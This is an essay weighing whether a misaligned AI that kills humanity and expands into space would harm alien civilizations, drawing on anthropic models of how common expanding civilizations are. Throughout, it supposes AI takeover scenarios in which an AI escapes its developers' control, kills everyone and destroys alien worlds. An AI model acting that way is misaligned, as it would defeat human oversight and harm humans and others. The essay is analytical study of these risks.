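The training would also have to work on every AI that was able to leave, because a single careless developer could release one that overtook all the restrained ones. The restraint post suggests that the first restrained AIs might prevent this together if their dislike of being dominated were strong enough, but acknowledges that this would probably take more restrained AIs than aligned ones. Developers might skip the training if it made their systems less competitive, although most customers don't need an AI with galactic ambitions.

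Riché's proposal also has the uncomfortable implication that preventing an AI disaster on Earth could leave aliens worse off. An early AI strong enough to kill everyone but too weak to survive alone would leave the galaxies to aliens. Researchers who work on controlling early AIs are trying to prevent this kind of disaster. If they succeeded without making later AIs more likely to be aligned, they could increase the chance that a misaligned AI eventually expands. Riché thinks it unlikely that this would make their work harmful overall, but he doesn't rule it out.

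Others have considered influencing what a misaligned AI would be like, without trying to stop it from expanding. Forethought's *Project Ideas* discusses which kinds of misaligned AI would be preferable if one seized power, and *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* gives the treatment of alien life as a reason this matters. An AI that expanded but left room for alien civilizations would do them much less harm. Its developers would still face the same difficulty of making that disposition last.

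In Tremlett's debate, MacAskill said that hardly anyone is interested in making a misaligned AI's future somewhat better if it kills everyone, and that he didn't expect society to devote much effort to this even if the problem came to seem urgent. He saw this neglect as a reason to look into the problem, because work on AI takeover had also once seemed hopeless to him and later became practical. That is a fair reason to fund some research, but it doesn't show that a preference against expansion would survive in an AI that had escaped its makers' control, and the value of Riché's plan depends on that.

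### Whether aliens would use the space as well as humans

The 90% that Riché uses for the second hypothesis is deliberately cautious. His best guess is that other expanding civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as one from Earth, but his 80% confidence interval is wide, running from a quarter as much to twice as much.

Riché has two reasons for a guess so close to equality. The first is that nobody knows how being descended from humans would affect what a civilization does over billions of years, so he thinks the expected values should be nearly the same unless humans turn out to be very unusual. The second is that the contests that decide who expands may favour similar winners everywhere. Social species that trade and build large organizations face many of the same problems, and evolution may give them similar norms of fairness, reciprocity and punishment.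 He thinks the people who shape an expanding civilization from Earth might be only the ten most influential people in AI, or perhaps the top ten thousand. The relevant comparison would then be between these people and their alien counterparts, rather than between humans and aliens in general.

The evidence about humans is mixed. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Brian Tomasik, who thinks humans are plausibly more compassionate than a random alien civilization, but that computations inspired by human minds might involve more of what humans recognize as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted there, notes that humans have extended moral concern beyond their own tribes and partly to animals, but have committed genocides and greatly expanded factory farming. He adds that humans are the only known example of a species that might colonize space.

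MacAskill was sympathetic to treating humanity as a typical civilization, but he saw a problem with doing so strictly. If people can act now to raise or lower the value of Earth's future, that future has several possible values, and it seems arbitrary to pick one of them to assume for aliens. He preferred to ask how humanity's prospects compare with those of a random civilization. Riché replied that the problem is small if the possible values differ by less than 1%. He said larger differences would appear only when people could predict the effects of their actions much better, as they might when choosing the moral values of the first superintelligence.

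That reply is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which an expanding civilization from Earth is worth about 0.67 in the optimistic case and 0.02 in the pessimistic one, more than a thirtyfold difference. If alignment matters that much, so should evidence about whether humans are better or worse at it than aliens.

Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker in the same debate, rejected the similarity hypothesis because he can influence what humans do but not what aliens do. He asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much different from letting other civilizations take over. Riché answered that it would, because aliens still have a chance of giving their AI good values, while that chance has already been lost with a misaligned AI. This defends Riché's policy better than the claim that aliens and humans are alike, because stopping the AI is worthwhile if aliens would use the space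 better than the AI would, even if they would use it much worse than humans.

#### Whether good values are human values

Commenters under Tabarrok's essay disagreed about whether there is any common standard for comparing the two futures. David Mathers thought that humans were more likely than aliens to produce what effective altruists consider valuable, because that idea of value is a human one. Arepo replied that if people can discover moral truths as they discover mathematics, aliens are just as likely to discover them. If value is arbitrary, Arepo added, even humanity's descendants would be very unlikely to keep anything like present human values for billions of years.

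A third commenter, Linch, worried that aliens might, for instance, consider it acceptable to torture their children. Linch thought that humans who had reflected carefully were more likely than aliens to reach values Linch would endorse. Linch argued that this held even for a utilitarian who cares only about happiness and suffering, since the appeal of utilitarianism might be an accident of human evolution. In Linch's view, even a 20% chance of that would make a human future preferable, other things being equal. Arepo thought this conclusion too strong because many other considerations could outweigh it.

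Linch's argument works for choosing between a human future and an alien one, but it does little to weaken the case for stopping a misaligned AI. If there is a 20% chance that aliens would produce nothing of value and an 80% chance that they would do as well as humans, their future is still worth 80% as much as a human one on average. Using 80% instead of Riché's 90% lowers C in his optimistic case only from 0.5 to about 0.45. Displacement would be unimportant only if alien futures were worth a tiny fraction of human ones.

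#### Soares's much lower estimate

Soares thinks that a universe run by a random alien species would probably be much better than an empty one, and that civilizations of conscious sadists are fairly rare. But he suspects that the alien-run universe would be orders of magnitude worse than one run by humans who never built superintelligence. He considers that human future, in turn, orders of magnitude worse than one run by humans with an aligned superintelligence. He calls his numbers off-the-cuff and expects that some would change if he thought about them longer.

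If each of those steps were a factor of 100, an alien future would be worth a ten-thousandth of an aligned human one. In Riché's model, where aligning the AI is worth 1, stopping a misaligned AI from expanding would then be worth about 0.00006, even if two thirds of aliens succeeded at alignment. Tabarrok's argument would also no longer be convincing, because aliens could not make up for the loss of humanity.

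Part of Soares's reason is that aliens may not be conscious. He thinks consciousness arose in humans through a fairly accidental feature of their evolution, and he gives odds of only one to two or one to three that many advanced alien species have it. If only conscious well-being counts, this could remove most of the value of alien futures, but it would not by itself make them worth ten thousand times less. Soares also leaves open whether consciousness is what matters, since humans might value an alien society with a long history and a strange culture even if nobody in it felt anything.

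The rest of the gap comes from his belief that a good future has to satisfy many separate demands, and that a species that evolved elsewhere is unlikely to care about all of them. He expects aliens to come closer to satisfying them than a misaligned AI would, because evolution shaped both aliens and humans, while developers would train an AI by a very different process. He thinks it 90% likely that fewer than 1% of randomly produced superintelligent AIs would be conscious.

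But if value is that easy to miss, humans could miss it too. John expects an expanding civilization from Earth to achieve about 0.0001% of all possible value by default, because almost nobody would choose to use the stars in the way he considers best. By his standard, a human future that most people would call a success still falls far short of the best one. Someone who judges both futures this strictly can't assume that the human one would be thousands of times better than the alien one. It would be that much better only if humans would get most of the important things right and aliens would not, which Soares believes and Riché doubts.

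Soares also values meeting aliens, which the model leaves out. He suspects humans would be better off meeting them than having all the space to themselves, because the two could trade and learn from each other, and because it may be good in itself for each to have a fair share. He doesn't think humans should give up stars to make the shares equal. If much of the value of alien civilizations would come from these encounters, a misaligned AI would destroy that value by eliminating humans, even if it left the aliens most of their territory.

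## The view that harm to aliens adds little to an already strong case

Soares would like humans to meet aliens one day, but his case against building superintelligence now does not depend on aliens. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at MIRI, made that case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement includes a page titled *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, where they write that they care about the welfare of all kinds of minds, but that the topic doesn't seem important for the book's core argument.

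Someone who agrees that a misaligned AI would harm aliens can still think that this adds little to the case for preventing such an AI. The aliens may be too far away to be the main victims. Their loss may be tiny compared with humanity's, and humanity's loss may already be enough reason to prevent it.

### How far away the aliens are

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), Soares infers from the empty sky that the nearest advanced aliens are probably more than 100 million light years away. The inference takes four steps:

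1. An expanding civilization would change the galaxies it took in ways that others could see from far away, for instance by capturing most of their starlight.
2. Light from a civilization *d* light years away takes *d* years to reach Earth. If the civilization had begun expanding more than *d* years ago, humans would see its work by now, or its probes would already be here.
3. Humans see nothing of the kind, so the civilization's head start in years must be smaller than its distance in light years. Soares's example is that aliens who evolved a billion years before humans are probably more than a billion light years away.
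4. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so civilizations could have started at very different times. One within 100 million light years must have started in the last 100 million years. If start dates fell evenly across the past five billion years, the chance of that would be only one in 50.

A weakness of the fourth step is that humans could only have evolved somewhere that aliens had not yet taken over, however crowded the universe is. It is therefore less of a coincidence than it seems that nearby aliens started late. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI from Earth to meet aliens hundreds of millions of years from now, if at all, and refer readers to a model by Robin Hanson and colleagues that accounts for this selection effect.

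Soares concludes that what humans do with AI decides the fate of the stars within about 250 million light years of Earth. Two civilizations that set out at the same time and speed would meet halfway, so this radius is consistent with neighbours about 500 million light years away. If galaxies are as dense in this sphere as in Ord's reachable universe, it contains about 70,000 of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts. The AI would find no expanding civilization to displace inside the sphere, and would meet the aliens at its edge, roughly where humans would have met them.

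Soares was instead arguing that friendly aliens would not make a human failure unimportant, because they are too far away to use this space soon. Unless the sphere contains little else to harm, his argument doesn't support the claim that the main loss would be human. The empty sky rules out civilizations that have visibly rebuilt their galaxies, but microbes, forests and quiet civilizations could exist in all 70,000 galaxies without anyone on Earth noticing. In a 2023 parable by Soares, reprinted in the supplement, a misaligned AI rips apart the stars of "fledgling alien civilizations" and kills their children.

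Distance doesn't permanently keep out expanding aliens, either. Soares gives four-to-one odds that aliens or an alien-built AI would eventually overpower humans if humans could never build superintelligence. So if nothing from Earth expanded, aliens would probably take the sphere eventually, and a misaligned AI that got there first would deprive them of all of it.

The size of the sphere also doesn't affect how the losses compare. If it were ten times as large, humans would have ten times as many galaxies to lose, and the AI would reach about ten times as many living worlds. The alien loss is relatively small only if each galaxy would have been worth much more to humans than the life already in it is worth.

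### How the two losses compare

The total view holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it. On this view, the loss to aliens can be an extremely small fraction of the loss to humanity.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in space that is now going unused. His conservative figure is ten billion biological humans around an average star, or 10²¹ people in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Suppose the galaxy also has one inhabited planet, with ten billion aliens whose lives are as good as human lives. If a misaligned AI kills them and takes the galaxy from humanity, the ratio is:

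10¹⁰ ÷ 10²¹ = 10⁻¹¹

The aliens' loss is then one hundred-billionth of humanity's. The example puts ten billion people on the alien planet and ten billion around each star, so the ratio equals the share of stars with an inhabited planet. A million inhabited planets in the galaxy would raise it to only one in 100,000.

Bostrom also considers people simulated on computers powered by a star's whole output. He assumes that each star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷, which gives 10²⁵ people per star. One planet of ten billion aliens would then be only 10⁻²⁶ of the loss.

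The ratio is this small on the assumption that humans would have filled the galaxy. Even if the chance of that were only one in a million, the ratio would still be one in 100,000. But if humans were certain to stay on Earth, and each of the 70,000 galaxies in Soares's sphere had one planet of ten billion aliens, the AI would kill 70,000 times as many aliens as humans.

The calculation also counts all the humans who might have lived around those stars, but only the aliens alive when the AI arrives. Those aliens might have filled the galaxy themselves. If the chance of that was one in a thousand, their expected loss is about a thousandth of humanity's, which is 100 million times the ratio in the original calculation.

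| What humans would have done without the AI | What the aliens lose | Alien loss ÷ human loss |
|---|---|---|
| Filled the galaxy with biological people | One planet of ten billion people | 1 in 100 billion |
| Filled the galaxy with simulated people | One planet of ten billion people | 1 in 10²⁶ |
| Filled the galaxy with biological people | A one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the galaxy themselves | About 1 in 1,000 |
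| Stayed on Earth, with ten billion people | One planet of ten billion people in each of 70,000 galaxies | 70,000 |

Only one civilization can fill a given galaxy, so the more likely aliens were to fill it, the less humans had to lose there. Bostrom recognized this problem. He based his estimates on the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way and has about 10¹³ stars, and noted that humans would be less certain to arrive first throughout a larger region. The proportion argument is therefore most convincing for the galaxies nearest Earth. Farther out, where aliens might have used much of the space, it depends on the same questions as the displacement argument.

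This view also depends on a galaxy full of people being vastly better than a planet full of them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from Forethought, describes a future with 100 billion very happy people and little suffering, and suggests that by common-sense standards it would have at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. The article doesn't endorse a low limit on how valuable a future can be, but many people share the intuition behind one. If every civilization's future has such a limit, humanity's loss is more like the loss of ten full planets than of 100 billion, and the loss of a single inhabited alien planet would no longer be negligible by comparison. A person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway, can even make the harm to aliens greater than humanity's loss.

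### Whether another reason could change a decision

Even if the ratio were large, harm to aliens might not affect what anyone should do. Bostrom calculates that, on the total view, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. He concludes that reducing this risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four", and counting harm to aliens can't raise that priority any higher.

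In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They list measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that they expect would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

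The calculation covers the whole package, so it doesn't prove that the AI measures alone would be worth their cost. They probably would be, because work on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, and AI is the largest of the three dangers in the estimates that Shulman and Thornley use.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad. If counting future generations in this way makes so little difference to policy, counting aliens as well may make even less. They also object that a government that took the far future as seriously as some philosophers do would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and would lose their support. A government that tried to protect trillions of living worlds would have the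 same problem.

#### Choosing between dangers

This shows that preventing misalignment is worth more than doing nothing. But Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, pointed out that the alternative to reducing extinction risk is doing other useful work, not doing nothing, and that if two options are close in value, a consideration that makes one of them several times less valuable matters a great deal.

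Bostrom's priority covers both a pandemic that kills everyone and an AI that kills everyone and expands, because both end humanity's future. If only humans count, reducing either risk by a percentage point is worth about the same, but if aliens also count, the AI is worse, as in Riché's model. Funders already have to divide money between the two risks. The foundation Open Philanthropy put 4.0% of its 2024 grant money into biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% into risks from advanced AI, according to Riché's post *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*.

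*Beyond Existential Risk* gives another case in which focusing on a single priority can lead to a bad choice. In its example, a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% less valuable if humanity survived. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would choose the world government, although it lowers the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what was possible. Treating all catastrophes as equally bad is a similar mistake if one of them would also destroy life elsewhere.

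Preventing harm to aliens would be the main reason for a few measures. Keeping a misaligned AI on Earth after it has killed everyone would do nothing for humans. The warning that Miller and Turchin propose could help humans, but its direct purpose is to protect whoever receives it. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund projects that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges for rebuilding civilization, if citizens are willing to pay for them. Citizens who cared about aliens could support projects to protect them in the same way. But the money could also go to more ordinary uses, and one commenter on the warning thought saving a life in sub-Saharan Africa would be better.

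#### People who give the far future little weight

For some people, the case based on harm to humans is weaker than Bostrom's ranking suggests. In 2003, Bostrom considered someone who doesn't count people who might never exist, and who expects nobody now alive to live long enough to use the stars. For this person, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. Bostrom calls that a large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't always come first. Harm to aliens could then determine which problem comes first, because the aliens in the AI's path will be born whatever humans do, so this person can't dismiss them as people who might never exist.

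The prospect of harm to aliens would not sway people who give the far future little weight simply because it is far off in time. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which some US agencies use, the deaths of ten billion aliens a thousand years from now count for less than one death today. Probes could not even reach the other side of the Milky Way in that time.

#### Risks accepted on humanity's behalf

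Present people's interests support paying for safety research, but they may not support waiting for it to succeed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that went well could extend this to about 1,400 years by curing ageing and disease. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy as long as:

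(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. Even when delay makes the AI safer, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. Someone who holds the total view would reject most such gambles for the sake of humanity's future, with or without aliens. But for someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning about present people, aliens could make a large difference, because they would share the danger and get none of the extra years.

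Suppose there are *H* humans, and *A* aliens who will be alive when the AI reaches them. If the aliens also have 40 years left each, the gamble is worth taking only if:

*H* × [(1 − *x*) × 1,400 − 40] > *x* × *A* × 40

With eight billion humans and ten billion people on each alien planet, the highest acceptable risk falls quickly:

| Inhabited alien planets the AI would reach | Highest acceptable risk of human extinction |
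|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 70,000, or one for each galaxy in Soares's sphere | 0.04% |

About 240 such planets across all the galaxies the AI could reach would lower the limit to 10%. Bostrom leaves aliens out of his paper as one of several "arcane" considerations, which he thinks are relevant and important but harder to deal with.

These limits assume that an AI that killed humanity would always kill the aliens too, and that an aligned AI would always spare them. If only one takeover in a hundred led to the aliens' deaths, the same limits would require a hundred times as many inhabited planets.

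## How much of the reachable universe other civilizations would claim

Other expanding civilizations limit the harm that an AI from Earth could do. They may already hold many of the galaxies it could otherwise reach, and they may later want many of the galaxies it reaches first. Estimating displacement therefore requires knowing what share of the reachable universe the AI would reach before anyone else, and how much of that share other civilizations would have claimed if nothing from Earth had expanded. The second number also affects how much of the AI's destruction can be attributed to it, since another civilization might have ruined the same worlds later.

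Nobody has seen an expanding civilization. The estimates all come from models that start with when humans appeared and how empty the sky looks.

### Fitting a model to an empty sky

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume that expanding civilizations appear at random, spread at the same speed in every direction, visibly change the space they hold, and stop only where they meet each other. The model's three parameters are how steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time, how often civilizations appear overall, and how fast they spread.

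The first parameter depends on the number of hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may have been one. If a planet needs to get through *n* hard steps, its chance of finishing within a time *T* follows a power law:

chance ∝ *T*ⁿ

If a civilization takes six hard steps to evolve, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce one. Biologists use the same power law for cancer, which typically requires six or seven unlikely mutations in a single cell.

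On the few planets that complete all the hard steps in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, however unlikely each one was, and the time left after the last step is about as long as the time between steps. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Intervals of that length would divide the period into roughly five, which suggests four hard steps. But life appeared within about 0.4 billion years, and intervals of that length would suggest 12 or 13 steps. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

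With that many hard steps, humans seem to have arrived strangely early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If their planets can produce civilizations, most civilizations should arise there, in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Their explanation for humans' early arrival is that expanding civilizations will fill the universe fairly soon, leaving no empty space for later ones to evolve in. Humans are not early compared with the other civilizations that arise before then.

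The model estimates its second parameter from humanity's date, treating today, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates when expanding civilizations start. Hanson and colleagues argue that this works even if humans never expand. Similarly, someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, even if they never jumped.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the third parameter, expansion speed, from the fact that humans see no expanding civilizations in the sky. In the model, these civilizations hold between a third and half of all space at the typical starting date. If they spread slowly, many of them would appear in the sky as patches much larger than the full Moon. Civilizations that spread at nearly the speed of light arrive soon after the light that reveals them, so few observers ever see one from outside. Hanson and colleagues therefore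 conclude that expanding civilizations travel at more than half the speed of light.

With these three parameters, the model estimates that expanding civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. It also estimates that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

If this is right, an AI from Earth would get very little of the reachable universe. Even 30 million galaxies is less than 0.2% of the 20 billion in Ord's estimate, and the sphere of 70,000 galaxies that Soares had in mind is just below the range. But the AI would take nearly all of its territory from others, because in this model expanding civilizations eventually fill everything.

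Neighbouring civilizations would take about twice as long to reach Earth as to meet an AI expanding from it at the same speed. If nothing from Earth expanded, they would therefore arrive in roughly 400 million to 4 billion years. If the AI destroyed a living world near Earth soon after leaving, it would lose at least that much time, even if the neighbours would have destroyed it too. For comparison, animals have existed on Earth for about 600 million years.

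### Two ways to reason from humanity's existence

Every civilization finds that it exists, whether civilizations are common or rare. What humans can learn from their own existence therefore depends on an anthropic assumption, a rule for reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who might have existed.

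Suppose two universes are equally plausible. The sparse one has a single civilization, which appears as early as humans did. The crowded one has 100, of which ten appear that early and 90 appear much later. A randomly chosen civilization is certain to be early in the sparse universe but has only a one in ten chance of being early in the crowded one, so self-sampling favours the sparse universe by ten to one. Self-indication favours the crowded universe by ten to one, because it has ten civilizations in humanity's position instead of one. Switching from self-sampling to self-indication would lower someone's confidence that humans are alone from 91% to 9%.

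Now suppose the ten early civilizations in the crowded universe expand and fill it before the other 90 can evolve. All the civilizations in that universe are then early, so self-sampling no longer counts against it. This is essentially how a deadline explains humanity's early arrival.

The self-indication assumption favours a crowded universe even without a deadline. The absence of visible alien civilizations limits how crowded it can be, because if expanding civilizations were too common, one would have taken the Milky Way before humans evolved.

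### Estimates based on self-indication

Lukas Finnveden used this limit in 2019 to estimate how much of the universe would be left for Earth. He assumed that expanding civilizations travel at 80% of the speed of light, and calculated that one could have reached the Milky Way by now from any of about 17 million billion Earth-like planets. Since no civilization seems to have arrived, the chance that such a planet produces an expanding one is almost certainly below one in a million billion.

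Self-indication pushes the estimate up towards that ceiling. Finnveden's median is about 4 in 10¹⁷. At that value, the expected number of civilizations to have reached the Milky Way by now is about 0.7, so an empty galaxy is only mildly surprising. He simulated the spread of civilizations across the universe for a range of such values and averaged the results.

On average, others have already taken 95% of the reachable universe by the time probes from Earth get there. In his summary, Finnveden says that others would eventually reach around 70% of the rest. For an AI from Earth, this means:

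taken from other civilizations: 5% × 70% = 3.5% of the reachable universe

would have stayed empty: 5% × 30% = 1.5% of the reachable universe

His detailed results give 64% instead of 70%, which changes the shares to 3.2% and 1.8%. About 10 billion galaxies are within reach at 80% of light speed. With the 70% figure, the AI would take about 350 million galaxies from other civilizations and 150 million that nobody else would have used.

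At Finnveden's median, probes from Earth are first to only 0.5% of the space they can reach, and others would eventually take almost all of it. Earth's average share is ten times higher because there is some chance that civilizations are much rarer, in which case Earth gets a large part of the universe. The share that others would take is more stable, staying between about 50% and 80% when he changes his assumptions about when planets form, how long civilizations take to evolve, and how fast they travel.

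Olson and Ord (2021) show in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* that self-indication also favours slow expansion, because slow expansion leaves more empty space in which civilizations like humanity can appear. Under self-indication, the initial weight given to each speed *v* is divided by *v*³. Someone who first thought 10% and 90% of light speed equally likely would end up favouring the slower speed by 729 to 1. For the same reason, self-indication lowers the estimated chance that a civilization like humanity will ever expand.

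A slow AI would be much less dangerous because it could reach far fewer galaxies. But Finnveden's percentages would stay about the same as long as probes refuel along the way, because slower civilizations would each cover less space while more of them could exist without having reached Earth.

Olson had earlier used self-indication to calculate the chance that at least one expanding civilization is close enough, and started early enough, for its light to have reached Earth. With *v* as a fraction of light speed:

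chance that one is visible = 1 − *v*³

This is 87.5% at half the speed of light and 27% at 90%. If astronomers searched the whole sky perfectly and found nothing, that would be strong evidence against slow expansion and would exactly cancel the shift towards low speeds. According to Olson and Ord's formulas, expanding civilizations would hold half of all space today on average. After a perfect search that found nothing, the average would still be about 42% if the civilizations travel at 90% of light speed. This is close to the 40% to 50% that Hanson and colleagues estimate by a quite different argument.

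### The case for being alone

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) applies both anthropic assumptions to a single, more detailed model. It adds easier evolutionary steps that only take time, one-off steps that a planet either passes or fails, and uncertainty about how long planets stay habitable and how dangerous the early universe was. Cook started with three different views of how common civilizations are and calculated how confident people should be that no other expanding civilization will appear in a volume the size of the observable universe.

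| Starting view | Confidence in being alone, with self-indication | Confidence in being alone, with self-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations fairly common | Under 0.1% | 64% |
| Balanced | Under 0.1% | 85% |
| Civilizations fairly rare | Under 0.1% | 92% |

Using the self-indication assumption, Cook confirmed Finnveden's conclusion that other civilizations exist. Using the self-sampling assumption, he got the opposite of what Hanson and colleagues had found, although he thinks they implicitly used it too.

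He also describes two simulated universes. In the first, about 7,000 expanding civilizations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, and they already hold 22% of it. A civilization from Earth would get about 0.1% of the region that light leaving Earth today could reach, which is still more than 100,000 galaxies. In the second, only about 150 civilizations appear in the same volume, and Earth's would get 31% of the region it could reach. An AI from Earth would take hundreds of times as much space in the second universe, and each neighbour it met would be much farther away.

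Cook traces his disagreement with Hanson to the choice of reference class. Hanson and colleagues compare humanity with civilizations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth when they estimate the number of hard steps, but with civilizations on all planets when they argue that humanity is early. Cook thinks they should use the same group for both. In the first group, humans are not especially early, because star formation is slowing and planets like Earth will have produced all their civilizations within about 50 billion years. In the second, finding ourselves on a short-lived planet is evidence that there are few hard steps, because if there were many, nearly all civilizations would be on planets that last much longer.

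Hanson replies in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this mostly repeats his own point, which is that without a deadline, people have to assume either few hard steps or short-lived planets. He says Cook's starting assumptions favour those explanations over a deadline. For example, Cook's median for the longest time any planet stays habitable is about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion years.

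Cook had also tried a median of 500 billion years, and self-sampling still gave about 58% confidence that we are alone. Hanson answers that this result comes mainly from scenarios with too few expanding civilizations to create a deadline, so it can't show that many hard steps and long-lived planets are incompatible when a deadline exists.

Hanson's deadline could explain humanity's early arrival, but it isn't necessarily the most likely explanation. If planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, there is little to explain. To stay warm, these planets have to orbit so close to their stars that one side may always face the star and flares may be dangerous. Cook agrees that if people were certain such planets could support advanced life, self-sampling would also make other expanding civilizations likely. So for people who accept self-sampling, finding out whether these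 planets are habitable could do much to settle the question.

### How Riché reaches 84%

Riché's conservative figure, 64%, is the share of Earth's territory that others would eventually reach in the detailed results of Finnveden's model. His best guess, 84%, comes from Cook's model. He measured the area under one of Cook's graphs, which implied that on average about 16% of Earth's territory would stay empty if nothing from Earth used it.

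Both averages give extra weight to universes with many civilizations. Riché justifies this with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, including news about what others who think the same way will do. A large enough universe contains exact copies of humanity, too far away for either to affect the other. When people here decide something, their copies decide it too. Suppose a crowded universe would contain ten copies and a sparse universe one. Each decision would be made ten times in the crowded universe, so an evidential decision theorist would care ten times as much about getting it right there.

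Each civilization also gets less space in a crowded universe, so each copy's decision matters less. Riché's 84% accounts for both effects. If he had counted copies and ignored how much space each would get, Cook's model would have given 90%.

Causal decision theory, the main rival, counts only what a person's own choice causes, so distant copies add nothing. On this basis, Riché puts the share that others would recover below 50% with Cook's estimates and below 1% with Finnveden's. The figures drop so far because an AI gets far more space in universes where it has no competitors. Suppose it is equally likely that Earth is alone and that Finnveden's averages are right. If Earth is alone, the AI takes the whole reachable universe and displaces nobody. Otherwise it takes 5%, including 3.5% that others would have used. On average, it takes 52.5% of the reachable universe, but only 1.75% from other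 civilizations. Only about 3% of what it takes would therefore have gone to others, despite a 50% chance that aliens would claim most of the universe.

People who reject evidential decision theory can still reach 84% if they accept self-indication. They don't count their copies' decisions, but they consider crowded universes more probable, in proportion to the number of copies in them. Finnveden points out that the two approaches always recommend the same actions to someone who holds the total view. But Cook found that evidential reasoners who care about average well-being instead of the total should mostly act as if Earth is alone, unless they expect large gains from trade with aliens.

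Riché mentions two corrections with opposite effects. If humans died out, another species on Earth might build an expanding civilization within the one or two billion years that the planet stays habitable, so even less of the space would go unused. (An AI that killed everyone and stayed on Earth could prevent this.) But some stars would burn out before aliens reached them, since aliens might arrive tens of billions of years after Earth's probes would have. His rough guess is that this lowers the figure from 84% to 79%. Both corrections matter less than the choice of decision theory or anthropic assumption.

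### Whether humanity's early arrival needs explaining

The argument for a deadline assumes that humans belong to a larger group of civilizations and arrived early within it. A letter published by Inference denies that this group exists. It argues that human evolution depended on so many accidents that no life elsewhere will resemble humans more closely than chimpanzees, naked mole rats or even frogs do. Since Hanson excludes these relatives from "advanced life", the letter concludes that his category contains only humans.

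This is a serious objection if technology requires something much like the human path. But an alien could build spacecraft without resembling a human in any other way, and Hanson and colleagues allow for many routes to advanced life, including on ocean worlds. If the letter is right, the AI would have no expanding civilization to displace, which would remove the case for the second view. There would also be nobody to stop the AI from reaching every living world within range, so the case for the first view would be stronger.

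*Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, an online post, suggests that most civilizations accidentally create an AI with goals of its own fairly early in their history, and that this AI wipes out all sentient life and then hoards the available energy. If so, most people who ever live will find themselves in a young civilization, so it is not surprising that humans do. It also includes a guess that most universes have at most one civilization, so even if most civilizations create such an AI, the one from Earth would not necessarily have many rivals.

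The post disputes whether it is natural to treat humanity as a random sample. The answer depends on whether one counts civilizations or individual observers, and on whether observers inside expanding civilizations are included. In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) uses anthropic reasoning to argue against Hanson's hypothesis altogether.

### Whether expansion would be visible

All these estimates rely on the fact that we see no alien civilizations, which is weaker evidence if expanding civilizations are hard to see. Cook cites an infrared survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found none where a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. A civilization using a tenth of the light could have gone undetected, and 100,000 galaxies is a tiny sample of the billions within reach.

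Hanson and colleagues consider the possibility that alien territory looks only slightly different from empty space. If so, they could not use the empty sky to estimate how fast civilizations expand, and expansion might be much slower than they think. Astronomers might be able to find the borders of alien territories as long, faint arcs across the sky. Visibility makes less difference in Finnveden's model. He first assumed that humans would notice a civilization only when it arrived. For expansion at half the speed of light, the share of Earth's territory that others would take fell from 64% to 56% when he assumed instead that humans could see a civilization from afar.

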